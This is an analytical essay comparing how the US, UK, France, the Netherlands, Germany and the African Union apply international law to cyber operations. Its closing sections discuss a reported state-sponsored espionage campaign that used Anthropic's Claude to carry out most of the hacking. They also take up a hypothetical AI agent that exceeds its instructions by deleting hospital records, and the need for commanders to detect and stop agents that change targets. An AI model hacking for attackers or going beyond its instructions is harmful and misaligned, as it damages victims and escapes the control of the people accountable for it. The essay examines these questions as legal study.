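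| Netherlands | Unclear (inferred) | Possibly a breach of sovereignty (inferred) | Use of force and probably armed attack (inferred) |
| Germany | Probably no breach (inferred) | Probably a breach of sovereignty (inferred) | Use of force and probably armed attack (inferred) |
| African Union | Breach of sovereignty (stated) | Breach of sovereignty (stated) | Use of force and probably armed attack (inferred) |

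The British conclusion about the files relies on both the UK's rejection of a separate rule of sovereignty and Braverman's view that routine information-gathering is not coercive. The German conclusion is less certain because Germany's list of possible violations is not exhaustive.

The Dutch entry for the hospitals is only "possibly" because the Tallinn Manual records no consensus on temporary loss of function. According to Just Security, the consensus covered physical damage, injury and relatively permanent loss of function. If the shutdown physically harmed patients, the Dutch and German cases for a breach would both be much stronger.

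### Whether law read so differently can be sufficient

These differences support an objection to the claim that existing law is enough, because officials need to know what the law permits before they act. Government lawyers in London and in an African capital could read the same judgments and give opposite advice about copying the files. If the victim then responded with countermeasures, the agency's government might see that response as the first unlawful act.

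Braverman replied that what matters in practice is whether a state has broken the law, and that differences in reasoning "must not obscure the common ground". The table supports this for the most serious case, the air traffic control operation. Every government would condemn it, and it would be unlawful even if they disagreed about the exact threshold for an armed attack. Her reply also holds fairly well for the hospital shutdown. The UK would call it intervention, while France and the African Union would call it a breach of sovereignty, but all three could condemn it together.

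The African Union and the UK can still reach different results when harm spreads beyond the intended target, because their reasoning differs. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which the UK attributes to Russian military intelligence, disrupted Ukraine's government, banks and energy sector, then spread around the world and cost companies hundreds of millions. The African Union says that such effects in a third state may breach that state's sovereignty. The UK's position would require showing that the operation coerced the third state, which is difficult if the attackers had no interest in it.

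Braverman's reply does not help with the copied files, because the governments disagree about whether copying them is lawful. This is a serious limitation, since espionage is a large part of what states do online. A defender of the British view could say that existing law still settles the question, because states may do whatever it does not forbid. But the African Union also bases its answer on existing law, and no court has decided between the two.

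Egan notes that nearly all states spy, but governments usually hide their spying instead of defending it as a right, so the practice is weak evidence of *opinio juris*. Egan's speech is evidence of the American view, which the African Union's text contradicts.

The African Union's warning that a threshold of harm would favour powerful states applies to espionage. States with advanced cyber forces could search foreign networks for years without crossing the threshold, while many of their targets could neither detect the intrusion nor do the same in return. Opinio Juris also says that nearly all African Union members are far more likely to be targets of such operations than to launch them.

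That explains why African governments prefer a rule without a threshold, but it does not prove that customary law already contains such a rule. France's position suggests that the preference is not limited to weaker states, although the French text concerns intrusions into French systems and does not discuss what French agencies may do abroad.

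## Responsibility, lawful responses and what the positions say about AI

Governments seldom know at once who is behind a cyber intrusion. Before using countermeasures, they have to link the intrusion to a state, decide how sure they need to be, and perhaps warn the state they blame. The American, European and African positions all start from the customary law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in draft articles in 2001, but they differ on four practical questions. The American row in the table reflects the speeches of 2012 and 2016.

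| Government | Must an accuser publish its evidence? | Is due diligence a binding duty? | Must a victim give notice before countermeasures? | May other states join in countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Promoted as voluntary cooperation | Generally yes | Not addressed |
| United Kingdom | No | Not yet | Not always | Open question |
| France | No | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No |
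| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes, unless urgent | Not addressed |
| Germany | No, but it should substantiate the accusation | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| African Union | Not addressed, but the accuser bears the burden of proof | Yes, within each state's capacity | View reserved | View reserved |

### Whose acts count as the state's

If a military hacker disobeys an order to stay out of a hospital network, the hacker's government is still responsible for the break-in. The German government says that operations by state organs, and by bodies exercising governmental authority, are attributable to the state even if they wholly or partly exceed that authority or contravene instructions.

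International law treats private hackers' acts as a state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Braverman said this applies to ransomware gangs just as it does to armed groups and corporations. The degree of control required is less clear. Germany says the state must control the specific operation or set of operations, but need not know or influence every technical detail. The Dutch government calls the threshold high and says that funding a group does not meet it.

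Funding hackers can still be unlawful in itself. The African Union says the ban on intervention also forbids states to organise, fund or assist private groups that intervene in another country. On this view, the victim state would have to prove the support and the intervention, but not that the sponsor controlled the hackers. This makes it harder for a government to avoid responsibility by paying a group without controlling what it does.

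The African Union accepts the customary rules of attribution "subject to the emergence of specific rules", which allows for rules written for cyberspace. Germany also makes an exception for special rules that displace the general ones, but does not suggest that cyberspace needs any.

### Proof and public accusation

Egan said that international law sets no explicit standard of proof for attribution and cannot require absolute certainty. A state must act reasonably on the information it has gathered. If it misjudges the facts and takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it may itself be responsible for breaking the law.

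The European governments agree that an accuser need not publish its evidence. The French Ministry of Defense says that evidence helps to make a public accusation legitimate, and that France can respond even if it never publicly names the culprit. Germany says states should provide information and reasoning, and try to clarify the allegation with the accused state where possible. The Dutch government says evidence in the legal sense matters only if a case goes to court, where a state may have to justify its countermeasures. It adds that the proof required depends on the seriousness of the alleged breach and of the planned response.

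The African Union places the burden of substantiating a claim on the state that makes it (paragraph 62). This does not necessarily conflict with Egan's view, because the African Union does not say that the evidence must be public or that the accuser must produce it before responding. A government that kept its evidence secret until a court asked for it could arguably satisfy both positions.

The difference matters more when governments make accusations without going to court. In December 2017 the UK and six partners attributed WannaCry, a ransomware attack that affected 150 countries, to North Korean actors. Wright argued that attributions become more certain as more states take part. This is true if each state checks the evidence independently, but less so if they all rely on one ally's intelligence. Under the African rule, an accused state has stronger grounds to demand the evidence for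 such an attribution.

### Due diligence

A victim state that cannot prove who ran a cyber operation may still be able to stop it. The Dutch government says that if attackers use servers in another country against the Netherlands, it can ask that country to shut them down, whether or not a state is behind the attack. It bases this on the duty of due diligence, which France, Germany and the African Union also consider binding.

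The British government disagrees. Its *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that states' description of the duty as a non-binding UN norm shows that there is not yet enough practice to establish a specific customary rule in cyberspace. This is not a strong argument. Egan also treated the UN norms as voluntary, but acknowledged that they may overlap with conduct the law already requires.

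The British argument is also hard to reconcile with the UK's starting point that international law applies in cyberspace on the same basis as elsewhere. If the *Corfu Channel* judgment established a general duty, a government that believes existing law covers cyberspace should not need separate state practice in cyberspace to apply it. The UK could answer that the judgment did not establish such a general duty, but it does not argue this in its statement.

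The American speeches were more cautious. In 2012 Koh left open what states must do about "hacktivists" operating from their territory. In 2016 Egan listed a voluntary norm that a state should help other states mitigate malicious activity coming from its territory, but he did not say whether any binding duty existed.

For governments that accept the duty, an important question is what a state must know. The Dutch duty covers activity that a state knows or should know about, if the consequences for the victim are serious enough, even without physical damage. The African Union also refers to what a state "should have known", but it says that control over territory does not prove knowledge. Whether a state had reason to know depends on its information, technical and institutional capabilities, and money. A state that knew or should have known must take the measures it can, but it does not have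 to guarantee success.

According to the rapporteur's account on EJIL: Talk!, digital forensics experts representing Cameroon and Tanzania explained during the drafting how hard it could be for African states to fulfil the duty. The drafters then put more emphasis on international cooperation. This makes the duty fairer to poorer states, though it gives a victim less protection when the servers are in a country that lacks the means to investigate.

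France allows a victim state to respond to a breach of due diligence with diplomatic measures, countermeasures or a referral to the Security Council. It does not allow the use of force, even if the other state cannot stop a large-scale attack by a private group. France explicitly rejects the view of most of the Tallinn Manual's experts on this point.

### Countermeasures and necessity

Egan said that a victim must generally call on the responsible state to comply before taking countermeasures. This "prior demand" is meant to give the state notice of the complaint and a chance to respond. The Dutch government would waive notice if the victim had to act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. France also allows exceptions, and considers urgent countermeasures particularly relevant in cyberspace because attackers hide their tracks.

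The British exception is based on secrecy. Wright called prior notice the one area in which the UK departs from the International Law Commission's work on countermeasures. He argued that the law could not require the UK to expose "highly sensitive capabilities" to defend itself. Because a capability can remain secret for years, while urgency may last only hours, this exception could apply much more often than one based on urgency. A countermeasure is also supposed to make the other state comply with the law, and a state that does not know why its systems are failing may not understand what it is supposed to stop. The exception makes more sense when the response directly disables the system carrying out the attack.

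France says that only the victim may take countermeasures, so France could not take them on behalf of an ally. Braverman was more open to the idea because some countries cannot respond effectively alone. She said states could consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" a victim's request for a collective response, which leaves open whether the law already permits one. Allowing collective countermeasures would make the right more useful to small states, but it would also give powerful states more opportunities to act in other states' disputes.

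The African Union reserved its position on the legality of countermeasures in cyberspace (paragraph 10). This omission is significant because the African Union takes a broad view of sovereignty. If all unauthorised access to foreign systems is unlawful, a victim that enters the attacker's network to stop an operation needs a legal justification, and countermeasures would be the obvious one. The African Union says only that responses must comply with international law, including the obligation to respect territorial sovereignty (paragraph 63).

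The British government recognises fewer cyber operations as unlawful than some other Western governments do, so it can lawfully use countermeasures less often. If it does not consider a theft of files a breach of international law, it can respond only with retorsion.

A state that cannot identify the attacker may instead be able to plead necessity. This excuses an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The Dutch government counts electricity, water and banking as essential interests, and says a state need not establish who caused the danger. The response must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Egan, France and Germany also accept the plea in exceptional circumstances, but the African Union has reserved its position on the limits of necessity too.

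### What the governments say about AI

The positions contain very little about AI. Braverman mentioned it once, saying that a cyber framework founded on international law could support technology partnerships and help "unlock the potential" of AI and quantum computing. She did not say how the law applies to an AI system that carries out a cyber operation. Koh and Egan did not mention AI, and the term does not appear in the British statement of 2021 or the Dutch appendix. Germany discusses attribution, countermeasures and the review of cyber weapons without mentioning AI.

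The French ministry uses the phrase "autonomous cyberoperations" in a passage about whether digital activity alone could amount to an armed conflict. The phrase refers to cyber operations conducted without conventional fighting, not to operations run by AI.

The African Union does not mention AI either, though it says twice that its views may develop as technology changes (paragraphs 10 and 68). In a section on capacity-building proposed by Algeria, it calls for access to relevant technologies and help with national cybersecurity strategies and emergency response teams. It also asks that any future development of the rules take full account of the needs of developing countries (paragraph 66). The rapporteur describes the section as a policy statement rather than an account of legal duties. If governments did negotiate rules on AI, African states could still cite it to ask for technical help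 as well as legal limits.

The Dutch government comes closer to addressing emerging technology when it discusses human rights. It says that the growing ability to collect, store and process data raises new privacy questions, some of which may eventually require further national or international regulation. For now, it believes existing human rights instruments provide "sufficient scope" to protect those rights in cyberspace. This explicit claim of sufficiency dates from 2019 and concerns only human rights.

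France and Germany also have rules for software that acts without continuous human control. France says that using malware that spreads with no possibility of control or reversal, and is therefore likely to cause significant damage to critical civilian systems, violates humanitarian law. Germany prohibits viruses designed to spread their harmful effects uncontrollably, but would allow malware that spreads widely if it damages only a specific military target. Both rules concern armed conflict, and neither government wrote them with AI in mind. But both governments already judge self-directing software by whether its effects can be limited, which is also a useful test for AI agents.

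### Applying the rules to an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's Claude model against companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved important steps, while the AI carried out most of the hacking. The national positions do not cover how the law would apply to such a campaign, so the conclusions below are inferences from their general rules.

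Using AI would not change the basic disagreement about espionage. The African Union would still consider the unauthorised access unlawful, while the United States would not consider it unlawful in itself. Anthropic's finding would not settle attribution either, because state sponsorship is not a legal test. A victim would need to show that the hackers belonged to a state organ or acted under a state's instructions, direction or control, and financial support alone would not satisfy the Dutch government. Germany would allow a victim to consider assessments from credible private organisations, so a company's report could form part of the evidence.

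#### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose an intelligence service tells an AI agent to copy files from a ministry, and the agent also deletes records from a hospital. The simplest view is that the agent is a tool, so its acts are the acts of the service that used it. The German rule that a state remains responsible for an official who deliberately ignores orders supports the same result by analogy, since it would be odd for the state to escape responsibility when its software departs from instructions.

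The argument against this is that the rule on exceeding authority concerns people and institutions, which can hold authority and receive orders in a way that software cannot. It may also seem unfair to hold a state responsible for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen, but that objection bears more on whether the state broke a particular rule than on whether the act was its own. Germany, for example, considers an intervention prohibited only if the state intended to intervene, so an accidental deletion might not break that rule even though it was attributable to the intelligence service.

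The victim could still rely on sovereignty under the German, French or African positions, though under Germany's the harm would have to meet a threshold. An accidental deletion would be harder to condemn under the British position, because the UK recognises no separate rule of sovereignty and the agent's mistake might not be coercive. As AI agents make more decisions themselves, unintended damage could become a more important test of the British approach.

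Attribution is harder for private contractors because Germany's rule on exceeding authority covers organs and bodies with governmental powers, but not hackers for hire. If a contractor's agent stayed within the planned operation but used an unexpected technique, attribution would be fairly easy because Germany does not require control over technical details. If the agent attacked an unrelated country, the contractor's government could argue that it never controlled that operation. Under the current test, it is unclear how far an agent can depart from the plan before it is conducting a different operation.

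#### What the host state must know

An AI service used in an attack may run on servers in a country with no connection to the attackers. Under the African Union's position, that country would have to act if it knew, or should have known, that an unlawful operation was originating from or passing through those servers. The government would not automatically be treated as knowing what the company running the service knew, but it could not easily deny knowing about the operation if the company had warned the authorities.

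It is less clear whether a government "should" discover such use before anyone reports it. A strict reading of the Dutch standard might require some supervision of AI companies, since a state that doesn't look for such use will seldom learn of it. But general monitoring of users' conversations could violate their privacy, and the Dutch government acknowledges that states still debate what the duty requires in cyberspace. A reasonable middle course would be to expect governments to have a way of receiving specific warnings and to act on them.

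The African Union's emphasis on capacity would place heavier expectations on the rich countries where large AI companies operate. The effect would depend on whether those countries accept the duty. Egan's voluntary norm would encourage the United States to help, but a victim would have no legal claim if the United States refused.

#### Notice at machine speed

A victim of the 2025 campaign that knew who was responsible would have had time to make a demand before responding, because Anthropic detected the campaign in September and reported it publicly in November. A different operation might finish in minutes, in which case the Dutch and French exceptions for urgency, and the British exception for secrecy, could allow a victim to act without warning. Egan's rule is also somewhat flexible, because he said "generally" and would judge each demand in light of the circumstances.

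Attribution is a bigger obstacle to a fast response than the requirement to give notice. Wright said that a victim must be confident of its attribution before it responds, and Egan warned that the victim bears the risk of getting it wrong. Germany adds that cyber countermeasures are particularly likely to have unwanted side effects and require careful examination. An automated system that struck back at the apparent source of an attack could meet these conditions only if it could reliably identify the responsible state, which is difficult when attackers use other people's computers. It could still block traffic and isolate machines on its own network, since such defensive steps do not normally need to be justified as countermeasures.

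The attack may also be over by the time the victim identifies the attacker, leaving nothing for a response to stop. The UK government says that a pattern of brief cyber activities might together amount to an unlawful act that justifies a response. This reasoning would suit repeated attacks by AI agents, but the victim would still have to show that the same state was responsible for enough of them to form a pattern.

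#### Legal review of AI weapons

The weapons review Koh described would probably not have covered the 2025 campaign, because the review applies to weapons used in armed conflict and the campaign was espionage. It would be more relevant if a military wanted to use an AI agent to disable an enemy's air defences. In the first of its two stages, lawyers would ask whether the agent was inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it while respecting distinction and proportionality.

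The first stage might reveal little about a general-purpose AI model, which can have many lawful uses. Germany says that cyber tools are typically tailored to a target, so developing them often coincides with planning an operation. But a company may build a general-purpose model years before a military decides how to use it. A useful review would have to cover the whole system, including the instructions given to the model, the networks it could reach and the actions it could take without approval. Lawyers might also need to repeat the review after a significant update.

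The second-stage review of each operation would matter more, but an agent could choose a new route or target after lawyers had approved it. Germany requires those responsible to suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and suggests a deactivation mechanism as one possible precaution. For an AI agent, this implies that commanders must be able to detect a change of target and stop the agent in time, or confine it to systems they have already checked. The UK makes no allowance for the technical difficulty of doing this, since it says that the complexity of cyber operations does not excuse a lower standard of protection for civilians.
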